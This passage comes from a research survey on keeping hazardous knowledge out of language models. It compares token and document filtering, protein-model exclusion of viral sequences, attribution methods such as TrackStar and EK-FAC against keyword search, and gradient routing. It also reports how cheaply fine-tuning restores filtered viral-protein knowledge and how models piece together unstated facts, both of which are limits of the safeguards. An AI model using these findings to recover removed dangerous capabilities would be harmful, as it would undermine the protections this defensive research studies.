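| 521 million | 1.37 | 2.61 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 1.5× |
| 1,030 million | 1.27 | 3.04 | 0.44 | 1.01 | 2.2× |

Token removal reduced performance in both medicine and biology about twice as much as document filtering did. The ratio between the two losses was nearly the same for both filters at every size, so on these numbers token removal is stronger but hardly more selective.

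This doesn't refute Rathi and Radford, because the exam scores cover only one setting of each filter at each model size. Their document filter would have had to remove more documents to reduce medical knowledge as much as token removal did, and it might then have reduced biology knowledge more. Rathi and Radford tested this by varying the threshold, but at only one model size and only by measuring loss on text. There is good evidence that removing tokens reduces medical knowledge more, but weaker evidence that it preserves more biology knowledge.

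The two papers also differ on durability. At 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford's figures imply that token removal took nearly nine times as much fine-tuning to undo as document filtering. The highest ratio in Glarou and Jaggi's results is about two. Their largest model was smaller, and the ratio tended to rise with model size, which may explain part of the difference.

### What happens when the labels are wrong

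Rathi and Radford's best classifier disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. To see how much errors matter, they randomly flipped more of the classifier's labels and trained new models on the resulting data. The first few extra errors weakened the filter greatly, and further errors had progressively less effect.

A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering its threshold. The filter then removes nearly all the medical text and much of the biology, but a large enough model can still learn the biology from what is left. Rathi and Radford found that lowering the threshold works better as models grow, but the more text they removed, the worse the models did at everything. A lower threshold therefore gives up some of the precision that was the reason for removing tokens.

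Labels for training a token classifier can be fairly crude. Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents and gave each token the label of its sentence or document, and the resulting filters were only slightly worse. They also trained stronger classifiers on labels produced by weak ones. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one when both classified tokens, but did worse when both classified documents. The option of using crude labels is useful for hazardous subjects, where a ready-made sparse autoencoder may lack the right features.

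Rathi and Radford also found that classifiers with better test scores made better filters when each removed 20% of tokens. Chen and colleagues' best-scoring method made a poor filter, but they had tested it on documents written by a language model, whereas Rathi and Radford used real ones. Test scores may therefore be a reasonable guide if the test documents resemble the training corpus.

Random errors probably weaken filtering less than real ones, which can leave a whole part of the subject unfiltered. Two other teams deliberately let some of the unwanted text through. Both were mainly studying a different method, which confines the unwanted knowledge to certain parameters during training and then deletes them, but they used ordinary filtering for comparison.

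In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained small models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to filter out the Spanish. When even a small share of the Spanish stories got past the filter, the model became much better at Spanish. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) filtered out specialist subjects such as cybersecurity and nuclear physics, with labels for only half of the training data. The filtered models predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an unfiltered model trained with 85% of the compute. These results are a bad sign for fact tracing, because removing a short list of traced documents leaves much of the relevant text in the training data.

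### Knowledge and influence

Rathi and Radford's classifier detects tokens that express medical knowledge. They acknowledge that a filter should ideally remove the tokens that make the model more capable at medicine, whatever those tokens are about. Some medical tokens may not improve that capability, and some influential tokens may not look medical. They suggest attribution as one way to find the influential tokens directly.

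Rathi and Radford's results limit how much attribution could have helped in this case. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, so the text that the classifier let through can't have taught them much of what those exams test. Attribution might still have preserved more biology knowledge, but the models had little room to improve on the multiple-choice biology tests. The case for attribution may be stronger in larger models. They warn that a very capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples that the filter missed, and identifying those examples would then matter more.

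### Narrow and broad topics in text

The other way to spare harmless text is to filter out a narrower topic. Shilov and colleagues compared a narrow filter with a broad one on English Wikipedia, using models of 254 million parameters. The narrow filter removed only articles Wikipedia's own classifier labelled as biology, about 3.7% of the tokens. The broad filter also removed articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology.

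The broad filter removed more biology knowledge, but it damaged knowledge of the three neighbouring subjects so much that the narrow filter gave a better trade-off between removing biology and keeping those subjects. The broad filter was only slightly more durable: restoring the lost knowledge took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 85 million for the narrow filter. Both filters slightly improved performance on subjects such as history and culture, because all models trained for the same number of steps and the filtered ones spent more of them on those subjects.

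Roland and colleagues studied much smaller subjects, each only about 0.25% of the training data: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They trained models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters on data that kept virology but had the other three filtered out. At larger sizes, the filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones on the removed subjects but stayed close on virology and general text.

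They suggest that small models mostly learn general features of language, which help with every subject, while larger ones also learn things about a subject that they can't learn from text on other subjects. If so, filtering a narrow subject should work better in large models than small experiments suggest. But virology has little in common with Lisp or nuclear physics, so the experiment can't show how much a narrow filter would hurt a model's knowledge of a closely related subject.

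### Narrow and broad exclusions in protein models

A cleaner comparison of narrow and broad removal comes from protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, by predicting ones that have been hidden. Biologists use them to estimate, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, researchers trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 49.5 million sequences. They left out one of four sets, each of which contains all the smaller ones:

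| Left out of training | Sequences removed | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| All viral proteins and their close relatives | 2,363,337 | 4.77% |
| All viral proteins | 434,907 | 0.88% |
| Proteins of virus families that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants and fungi, among others) | 130,503 | 0.26% |
| Proteins of virus families that infect humans | 55,929 | 0.11% |

The close relatives are non-viral proteins whose sequences are at least 30% identical to that of a viral protein.

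The narrowest exclusion had much of the effect of the broadest. At 650 million parameters, the narrowest raised the average loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (the usual unit of loss), and the broadest raised it by 0.161. The broadest removed 42 times as many sequences, but its effect was only 1.6 times as large. For viruses on official lists of dangerous pathogens, which all four exclusions cover, the broadest raised the loss by only 0.015 nats more than the narrowest.

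But when the researchers excluded only some virus families, the models did about as well as before on most of the others. A developer who fails to exclude a dangerous family should therefore expect almost no protection against it.

Removing close relatives as well did deepen the loss, but only in the larger models:

| Parameters | Rise in viral loss from removing viral proteins (nats) | Further rise from removing relatives (nats) |
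|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | 0.0005 |
| 35 million | 0.019 | 0.0007 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | 0.012 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | 0.036 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | 0.086 |

In the two smallest models, the further rise could be chance. At 3 billion parameters, removing the relatives increased the effect by about half. Larger models seem to learn more about viral proteins from similar proteins that are not viral.

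Removing viral proteins from the training data barely changed loss on non-viral proteins, by at most 0.008 nats at any model size. Predictions of mutation effects followed the same pattern. As models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 99% as much as unfiltered models on non-viral proteins but only 36% as much on viral ones.

The effect varied widely between viruses, which the averages don't show. In the largest model, a single family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three-quarters of the rise in loss from removing viral proteins. The unfiltered models also performed best on this family, so filtering had the most room to worsen performance there. For many other families, the exclusion made little difference. The researchers trained each model only once, and they stopped well before the usual length of training for this type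 of model, while the effect of filtering was still growing.

The effect was also cheap to reverse. Fine-tuning on the removed sequences brought average performance on viral proteins back to the level of the unfiltered models at every size. The 3-billion-parameter model cost the most to fine-tune, at about 47 to 79 US dollars for 12 to 20 hours on one high-end graphics processor. These figures exclude the cost of collecting the sequences, but most of the sequences are public.

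### What carries over from proteins to text

The effect of model size probably carries over to language models, since Rathi and Radford, and Roland and colleagues, also found that filtering has more effect in larger models. The result on close relatives may carry over too. If larger language models get more out of related text, removing only the documents that state a fact would become less effective as models grow, because the model could piece the fact together from documents that never state it. However, no one has shown this for text with an experiment of the same kind.

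The low collateral loss is less likely to carry over to language models. The protein models evidently learned little about other proteins from viral ones. Medicine and biology, however, share vocabulary and ideas, and in both token-filtering experiments, removing medicine also reduced what the language models learned about biology.

The amount of fine-tuning needed for recovery doesn't transfer directly to language models either. After fine-tuning that took little compute, the protein models caught up completely, but O'Brien and colleagues' filtered language models were still behind. Larger protein models also needed more fine-tuning relative to their pretraining, while Rathi and Radford's larger language models needed less. These trends may differ because the protein models all trained on the same amount of data, while the larger language models trained on more than the smaller ones.

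The biggest difference between protein sequences and web pages is how well they are labeled. Public databases record which organism a protein comes from, so the researchers could sort millions of sequences with few errors. They could also find close relatives by comparing sequences. A web page can cover several subjects, and no comparably simple test can identify every page that implies a given fact.

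## Tracing experiments: which documents are found for a fact

To remove a fact by tracing, a developer first has to find the documents the model learned it from. Researchers test this by giving a method a fact and checking which documents it ranks highest. In these tests, keyword search is usually better than attribution at finding documents that state the fact. Attribution finds documents that have more effect on the model, but many of them don't state the fact.

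In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) defined the task of finding the training examples that state a given fact. They trained an existing language model further on Wikipedia sentences labelled with the facts each expresses. They then tested tracing methods on facts the model had got wrong before this training and right afterwards, because it had probably learned those facts from the labelled sentences. Scoring all 1.6 million training examples would have taken too much compute, so each method ranked only a few hundred candidates per fact, which always included the sentences that stated it.

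The tracing experiments compared attribution with BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 doesn't use the language model. The main measure was mean reciprocal rank, which is a method's average score over all facts. A method scores 1 for a fact if the first correct document is at the top of its list, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if third, and so on. BM25 scored 0.78 and the best gradient-based method scored 0.62.

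The order reversed on a second test with invented facts, where the same entity went by several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". The gradient method scored a perfect 1.00 and BM25 scored 0.88. Keyword search's lead therefore depends partly on the query and the documents using the same words.

### How TrackStar works

Chang and colleagues took the task from a few hundred candidates to a whole pretraining corpus. Their method, TrackStar, is a version of the influence functions described earlier, with changes that make it practical at that size. It turns the query and every training passage into a list of numbers and compares the lists:

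1. **Gradient.** Compute the gradient of the loss, on the correct answer for the query and on the full text for a training passage.
2. **Optimizer correction.** Divide each entry by the typical size of that parameter's gradient. The optimizer, the algorithm that updates the parameters in training, already keeps an estimate of this. The correction stops a few parameters with large gradients from dominating the comparison.
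3. **Random projection.** Multiply the result by random matrices to compress billions of entries into 65,536. This roughly preserves how similar two gradients are, and the compressed version can be stored once and reused for every later query.
4. **Hessian approximation.** Scale down the directions in which gradients are usually large. This stands in for the inverse Hessian in the influence formula. TrackStar estimates these directions partly from the queries themselves, which reduces the weight of about 1,000 directions that the queries have in common. Otherwise, passages that merely resemble the wording of the question tend to rank highly.
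5. **Unit length.** Divide each list by its length, so that only its direction counts.
6. **Dot product.** Multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The score lies between −1 and 1.

In symbols, steps 1 to 4 give

g(z) = R^(−1/2) · P · (∇L(z) / √V)

where z is the query or passage, V holds the optimizer's estimates, P is the random projection and R is the matrix used in step 4. The score is the dot product of the two g's after each has been divided by its length.

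Step 5 scales each list to unit length, which keeps a passage from ranking higher just because its numbers are larger. Suppose the query's list is (1, 0), a short relevant passage has (0.8, 0.6), and a long rambling one has (10, 40). Their plain dot products with the query are 0.8 and 10, so the rambling passage ranks first. After scaling, the scores are 0.8 and about 0.24, so the relevant passage ranks first.

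### Stating a fact and influencing the model

Chang and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on C4, a web corpus of 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens. They then searched all of C4 for each of 5,415 facts, written as prompts such as "Carleton College is located in the following country:". A separate language model judged whether a retrieved passage stated or implied the fact. They checked 200 of its judgements by hand and found that between 11% and 13% were wrong.

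To measure influence, they trained the finished model for one step on a single retrieved passage and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this separately for each of the top ten passages and averaged the results. The table includes Gecko, a search tool that compares texts by meaning, and two reduced versions of TrackStar.

| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with an entailing passage in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
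|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar without steps 4 and 5 | 0.003 | 1.5% | 0.04 |
| TrackStar without step 4 | 0.252 | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | 2.11 |

For nearly half of the facts, none of TrackStar's top ten passages stated the fact. But training the model on its passages raised the answer's probability about two and a half times as much as training on BM25's. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, Chang and colleagues also trained the model on sentences already labelled as stating the fact. These raised the answer's probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar chose.

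A passage that states a fact isn't necessarily the one that would most increase the model's confidence in that fact. However, the influence test favours TrackStar. The test measures the effect of one more training step, and TrackStar's gradient comparison roughly predicts that effect. The test doesn't show where the model originally learned the fact, because another step on a passage the model has already absorbed may change little, even if that passage was the source.

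The smaller test also showed how much the number of candidates matters. TRAK, an older attribution method, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.40 when it chose among a few hundred candidates, but 0.001 when it searched all 19.6 million sentences. Good results on a small collection may therefore not predict performance on a pretraining corpus.

### What the influential passages contain

When a passage that TrackStar ranked highly doesn't state the fact, it often shares a name with the query. For the query that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the top passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California who writes about Ethiopian human rights. The second was a comment on a song by a third Alemayehu that has Addis Ababa in its title. The model may have learned nothing specific about Shumye and predicted the city from his first name.

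Other passages contain the same kind of relation between different things. The top passage for "Disneyland is named after Walt Disney" was about how Gerlaw City is named after Robert Gerlaw. Some passages support the answer indirectly, such as one that gave a Dutch writer's birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a sensible guess for his native language. A few are irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast retrieved for the city where Cadillac was formed.

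The share of TrackStar's results that stated the fact depended on how common the fact was. Chang and colleagues counted the C4 passages that mention both parts of each fact, such as the college and the country. For facts with 100 to 1,000 such passages, close to 40% of TrackStar's top ten results stated the fact, and another 40% matched at least part of one of the names. Partial matches were more common for rarer facts.

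The share of passages that state the fact also fell for the most common facts, those with at least 10,000 mentions. Some of the queries for these facts were badly formed, such as "City is located in the following country". Chang and colleagues also suspect saturation, in which the model learns a very common fact so early that, by the end of training, the passages that state it produce almost no gradient. If so, a removal method that scores only the finished model could miss the documents for the facts the model has learned best.

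Chang and colleagues also traced the model's wrong answers for 1,592 facts. Only 28.5% of these answers had a supporting passage in the top ten, and many of those answers were right in another sense. For example, the model's answer for Ricky Gervais was "actor" when the expected answer was "comedian". For most of the rest, the passages matched only part of the query, which suggests that the model was guessing from names and other associations.

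A developer can't prevent such guesses by deleting the documents that state a fact, and deleting everything that supports them would remove a lot of unrelated text. This may matter less for hazardous knowledge, because a precise technical detail is usually harder to guess than a person's country or native language. But the TrackStar results cover only simple facts about named people, places and things, so they can't show how large the difference is.

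Larger models may be easier to trace. Chang and colleagues compared models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and found that TrackStar gave passages that state the fact a higher rank in larger models and later in training. They take this as a sign that better models rely more on such passages. Removing those passages might still not be enough, since larger models in the protein experiments also learned more from related sequences.

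### Why a good top ten is not enough

A developer who wants to remove a fact from training data needs to find nearly all the documents that state it, while one good source may be enough for someone who only wants to know where the fact came from. If 200 documents give the year the WHO was founded, a method that ranks one of them first and misses the other 199 gets a perfect score on both of Chang and colleagues' retrieval measures. Their second measure, "recall@10", is the share of facts with at least one correct passage in the top ten, not the share of correct passages found.

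In a test with invented facts by Akyürek and colleagues, on average 99.5% of the ten sentences that the gradient method ranked highest stated the fact, but those ten were only 8% of all the sentences that did. A longer list might have included the rest, but the top-ten score doesn't measure this.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, measured coverage directly. They fine-tuned a model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a made-up function always returns the same made-up value, so the model could not have learned them anywhere else. Each fact appeared in 1 to 50 documents, with different wording and examples in each. For a fact taught by 50 documents, they checked how many of those documents were among the method's top 50.

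The table gives the average share found, for 50 facts. The last two rows use corrections explained below.

| Method | 1 document per fact | 10 documents | 50 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| EK-FAC | 70% | 67% | 45% |
| TRAK | 88% | 24% | 7% |
| TrackStar (simplified) | 22% | 15% | 14% |
| EK-FAC, corrected | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| TrackStar (simplified), corrected | 86% | 98% | 100% |

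The uncorrected attribution methods missed more than half of the documents when there were 50 per fact. TRAK did very well with one document per fact but was nearly useless with 50, so testing it only on facts with a single source would have been very misleading.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. The usual loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token. They replaced it with −log[p / (1 − p)], the negative log-odds. The two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

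gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model has learned the value of a made-up function so well that p is 0.99, the usual gradient is only 1% as large as the other gradient. The words that state the fact then contribute little to the document's score compared with the rest of the text. This is a version of the saturation that Chang and colleagues suspected. The second correction was to score each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens instead of all of them.

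The corrections worked less well on harder tests. Yu and colleagues added one-line documents that copied the wording of the queries but were about other functions. Corrected EK-FAC still found every relevant document, but corrected TrackStar found only 13% on average. In another test, the model had to learn rules for sorting objects and apply them to new cases. Corrected EK-FAC found 55% of the relevant documents, and BM25 again found them all.

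Even the best of these results come from conditions very different from pretraining. The largest collection in these comparisons had 5,000 documents, and TRAK's collapse on Wikipedia suggests that results from small collections may not hold for larger ones. The version of TrackStar tested also lacked the optimizer correction and the adjustment for the wording of the queries, while BM25 had an easy task because each made-up function had a unique name that appeared in all of its documents.

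Keyword search has also found more of the sources of real facts than attribution methods have. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods, includes a test of 285 facts, each with ten supporting examples in a collection of 6,708. With a model of about a billion parameters, the keyword search method BM25 had a recall of 78% in its top 50 results, compared with 23% for the best gradient-based method. However, Yu and colleagues note that keyword search trails attribution methods on other tests in the same benchmark.

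### What happens when the documents are taken away

Chang and colleagues' influence test is also limited because it adds text to a finished model, whereas a filter removes text before training, and other documents may still teach the same thing. They chose this test because retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for every removal was infeasible.

Yu and colleagues did run a removal test, on a much smaller scale. They used Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia data and chose 50 facts that a 300-million-parameter model had learned from it. They used each method to select 11,522 training examples, the number labelled as stating any of the 50 facts, and then retrained the model without those examples. Models retrained with nothing removed answered 86% of the 50 questions about these facts correctly on average.

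| Examples removed | Share of labelled examples removed | Drop on the 50 facts (points) | Drop on other facts of the same kinds (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labelled as stating the facts | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| BM25's choices | 76% | 15 | 2 |
| TRAK's choices | 13% | 8 | 4 |
| EK-FAC's choices | 17% | 30 | 11 |
| Corrected EK-FAC's choices | 28% | 46 | 14 |

Removing every example labelled as stating the facts barely reduced accuracy, and the model still answered more than three-quarters of the questions correctly. Corrected EK-FAC removed only 28% of those examples but reduced accuracy five times as much. This is the best evidence here that influence scores can identify text worth removing that a search for the fact would miss.

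There are two reasons for caution. First, the model had already been pretrained on a web corpus that included Wikipedia, and this test removed text only from the later training. The model may have already partly known many of the facts and needed only a little practice with similar questions to answer correctly. Second, the labels miss sentences that only imply a fact. Akyürek and colleagues point out that "Obama was born in Honolulu" also teaches a model that he was born in Hawaii.

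Attribution also did more damage to other facts of the same kinds, such as other people's birthplaces when the target was a birthplace. Yu and colleagues explain that some of the highest-ranked examples teach the general pattern of answering such questions. Part of EK-FAC's success therefore came from making the model worse at a type of question, which is a form of collateral loss. Even so, the damage to the 50 target facts was about three times as great as the damage to these related facts, and facts of other kinds were almost unaffected.

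### Searching for the exact words

A simpler form of tracing looks for training documents that contain the same words as the model's output. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for a 32-billion-parameter model, searching its entire training data of 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. That is almost 30 times as much text as TrackStar searched.

OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the model's answer that also occur word for word in the training data. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which tend to be long or contain rare words, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks those documents with BM25. The search is fast because the index stores every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows, so finding a phrase is much like looking up a word in a dictionary. Tracing an answer of about 450 tokens takes 4.5 seconds on average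 and doesn't require computing gradients.

Liu and colleagues warn against reading the documents their tool finds as causes of the model's answer, or even as evidence for it. They built the tool to help people explore training data, and limited it to ten documents per phrase to keep the display manageable. A developer removing data could drop that limit, because the underlying index can count and retrieve every occurrence of a phrase. This would be a practical way to find all copies of a known sentence in a very large corpus.

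However, it would find only that wording. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test that renamed variables and functions in code. Each new name breaks up the matching text. OLMoTrace did well on seven-token snippets, which seldom contained a changed name, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens its mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 points (out of 100) below that of a competing method.

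BM25 is less strict because it ignores word order, but the query and the document must still share words. In *FASTTRACK* (2024), a paper on another tracing method, paraphrasing the queries in Akyürek and colleagues' Wikipedia test sharply reduced BM25's precision and recall. Its strong results in tracing experiments may therefore not carry over to a real corpus, because the developer has to know roughly how the documents word the fact.

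## Facts that are reworded or spread over many documents

Every removal method misses some documents, so its success depends on what a model can still learn from the ones that remain. Models learn about as much from rewordings of a fact as from exact copies, and sometimes more. They can also work out some facts that no document states. Removing only the plainest statements of a fact may therefore achieve little.

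### How often facts recur

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted how many documents in several large corpora mention both the subject of a quiz question and its answer, such as Dante and Florence for the question of where the poet Dante was born. Many of the facts in TriviaQA, their main set of questions, had between 100 and 100,000 such documents. In a sample of 300 such documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained something relevant.

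Models knew the common facts much better. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 of these documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) also found that a fact's frequency strongly predicts whether a model recalls it, and that this link appears early in pretraining.

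To check that the documents caused the difference in accuracy, Kandpal and colleagues chose 100 questions from each frequency range and deleted every document that named both the subject and the answer of any of these questions. They then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the remaining documents. This model did much worse than one trained on the full corpus when the deleted documents for a question had been numerous. The two models differed little on the rarest facts, because neither had learned them.

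This shows that removing documents can remove facts, but covering several hundred questions meant deleting about 30% of the corpus. The most common facts probably account for most of the deleted text. A hazardous technical detail is likely to be far rarer than Dante's birthplace, so the same rule would delete less text, but it would still miss any document that refers to the subject without naming it.

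### How many exposures a model needs

In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked how models learn new facts with each exposure. (The lead author of the TrackStar paper is a different Chang.) They wrote passages about invented subjects, such as a government of Mars, and inserted them into the pretraining data of OLMo, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Some passages appeared ten times in identical form, 100 training steps apart, some appeared ten times with new wording each time, and some appeared only once.

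Each exposure to a passage quickly raised the probability of the correct words. The probability then fell as the model trained on other text, but the gains from repeated exposures added up. Identical copies produced larger jumps than paraphrases, but the model usually forgot them faster, and by 2,000 steps the gains were similar. For a developer removing data, missing a paraphrase is therefore about as harmful as missing an exact copy.

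Chang, Park and colleagues suggest a "learnability threshold". If the gap between exposures to a fact is long enough for the model to completely lose what it gained from the first before it sees the next, it never learns the fact, however long it trains. If they are right, a developer doesn't have to find every document that contains the fact. Removing 360 of 400 evenly spread documents would make the average gap ten times as long, which might be enough to prevent learning. But the threshold is a hypothesis, and it would vary with the fact and the training settings. For example, the model forgot new facts much sooner when trained with batches a sixteenth of the usual size.

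Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, found a different sharp threshold, in the share of the training mixture that contains the facts. They trained models on invented biographies mixed with ordinary web text. A model with 410 million parameters learned almost none of the biographies when they made up 30% of the mixture or less, but about 80% of them when they made up 40%. Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. A model with 70 million parameters had still learned almost nothing after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

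The proposed explanation is that a model has limited capacity, which training allocates to whatever lowers the loss most. Facts that make up too small a share of the text don't lower the loss enough to be stored. Larger models have more capacity, so they can store facts that make up a smaller share.

No fixed number of remaining documents is therefore safe. A developer also can't reliably test a removal list on a small model, because the small model may fail to learn the fact from the remaining documents while the full-sized model learns it easily. But these experiments used hundreds of thousands of biographies that competed for space, so the threshold for a single fact could be quite different.

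### Learning from retellings

Real restatements are often more than paraphrases. For example, people write blog posts, textbook chapters and forum answers about published papers. *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models learn from these retellings as well as from the original.

The researchers took 36 documents (computer science papers, US court opinions and medical case reports) that were too new to be in the training data of OLMo 2, a later version of the same open model. They used a language model to rewrite each one as a blog post, a textbook chapter and a set of questions and answers. They then trained OLMo 2 further on different combinations of these texts, always with the same number of tokens about each document. The table gives the scores of the 7-billion-parameter model when trained under conditions close to its original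 pretraining. The factual questions are about something the original document states, and the inference questions require combining statements from it.

| Further training on | Factual questions | Inference questions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The original, paraphrases and retellings | 40.3% | 49.2% |
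| Retellings only | 42.3% | 50.9% |

The model that was not trained on the original documents scored highest, even on questions taken from sentences in those documents. Lee and colleagues checked whether the retellings had given away the answers, and found that the retellings contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases did. However, models trained only on retellings were worse at completing a sentence with the exact words of the source.

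This is discouraging for data removal, because a developer who deleted a paper and all its close paraphrases but left the blog posts about it might leave most of the knowledge in place. A search for the paper's key phrases would also tend to miss the retellings, since they use those phrases less. The benefit of adding retellings was small in a model with 1 billion parameters and grew with model size, up to 32 billion. However, the experiment packed accurate retellings into 100 consecutive training steps, while retellings on the web are scarcer and often wrong.

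Paraphrases helped only when the training batches were fairly small, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about them. They may matter more for whether the model can use a fact. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, fine-tuned models on invented facts, such as that a certain metal melts when it is cooled. Models trained on one repeated statement could often recite the fact but not apply it. Their accuracy was 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted answers that just stated the fact than when graders required a correct answer to the question. With 24 varied examples per fact, the gap was 3 or 4 points. Deleting exact duplicates but not the variations could therefore leave the more useful examples in the training data.

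### A removal list built from one corpus

A developer might also miss documents because the list came from too narrow a source. Researchers often use the document collections that accompany WMDP as examples of what to remove. In *SHRED*, a paper on an unlearning method, Hu, Rostami and colleagues (2026) checked whether these collections contain the answers.

They searched the matching collection for every distinctive word of at least seven characters in each correct answer. At least one such word appeared for 92.9% of the biology questions and 46.1% of the cybersecurity questions. This is a very loose test, because one shared word anywhere in thousands of pages counts as a match.

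Hu and colleagues read five of the cybersecurity matches and found that only one reflected shared knowledge. In another, the word "address" in a question about computer memory had matched a passage about network addresses. From these five, they estimate that the collection teaches the answers to roughly 10% to 15% of the cybersecurity questions. Five examples are far too few for a precise estimate, and the share of genuine matches could plausibly be between 1% and 70%. They didn't read any of the biology matches, so the 92.9% may be inflated too. The search could also have missed answers that the documents give in different words.

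Even so, the check exposes a weakness in any removal list based on a single corpus. If many of the answers come from elsewhere, the model could still give them after the whole collection was deleted from its training data. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that applying their unlearning method to the cybersecurity collection lowered the WMDP score by only about 3 to 5 points.

A topic filter can partly avoid this problem because it uses the collection only to learn to recognize the subject, then searches the whole training corpus. O'Brien and colleagues' word list worked this way, though it would still miss knowledge written about in different words. Fact tracing can also search the whole corpus, but only for facts that someone has thought to write as queries. When a question tests a skill, neither method has an obvious set of documents to remove. For example, one of the questions Hu and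 colleagues read asks what a short program would print, and a model can work that out without having seen the answer in training.

### Facts that no document states

Even if a developer deleted every statement of a fact, a model might be able to infer it from hints in the remaining text. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots* by fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on documents that each contained one small clue.

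In the best-known test, researchers replaced the names of five large cities with codes, such as "City 50337" for Paris. The training examples gave only distances and directions between a coded city and a known one, such as Sydney. To make the test harder, the researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the coded city and added random errors to the distances. Each coded city had 5,045 examples, and none identified the city.

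They then asked GPT-3.5 which city the code stood for, without showing it any of the examples. It named the right city 56% of the time on average. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a food eaten in the city, with foods from neighbouring countries as the wrong options, it gave the correct answer a probability of 57%.

Other tests used different kinds of clue:

- **Coins.** Each example gave the result of one coin flip. Telling a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that does so 80% of the time takes at least 122 flips for 90% confidence. The models' answers were not very accurate, but they leaned the right way often enough to identify the coin in 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models.
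- **Functions.** Each example gave one input and output of an unnamed function. GPT-3.5 could often write out the rule if it was simple, such as "add 14", but had trouble with more complicated ones.
- **Mixtures.** The examples came from two functions, with no names to tell them apart. GPT-3.5 did better than chance at identifying the pair, but still poorly.

The models seem to have made these inferences during training. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of the examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead, it did worse on every task they compared.

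It isn't clear how much models infer hidden facts from scattered clues in ordinary pretraining. Treutlein and colleagues built data sets in which almost everything was a clue to the hidden fact, whereas most of the text around the clues in a web corpus is unrelated. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge in this way. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks used to test both models, and today's models are far more capable than either.

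Tracing a fact is hard when the clues to it are scattered, because no small set of documents is responsible for it. Each of the 5,045 distances has only a small influence on the answer, and any one of them could be removed without changing it. A text search for the fact would find none of them. A topic filter does better if the clues all belong to the unwanted subject, since it removes them even if nobody has worked out what they imply, but it misses clues in neighbouring subjects. Treutlein and colleagues give descriptions of standard laboratory procedures as an example of text that might hold such clues.

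### Training methods that allow for missed documents

Instead of trying to find every document, a developer can change how the model learns from the ones it misses. Gradient routing, the method that Shilov and colleagues compared with ordinary filtering, reserves a small part of the model for the unwanted knowledge and deletes it after training. Their version treats three kinds of text differently:

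- On text labelled as unwanted, training changes only the reserved parameters.
- On text labelled as safe, the model runs with the reserved parameters switched off, so it learns to manage without them.
- On unlabelled text, the model trains normally.

The method relies on an effect called absorption. Once the reserved part holds most of what the model knows about a subject, training on unlabelled text about that subject mainly changes the reserved part too. Deleting the reserved part then removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled text.

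Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024. Nardo (2025), in *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, summarises their early test on children's stories that mention forests or trees. When half of these stories were labelled, gradient routing raised the model's loss on them by about 0.5, compared with 0.3 for filtering. When only a quarter were labelled, both increases fell by about half, to 0.25 and 0.15.

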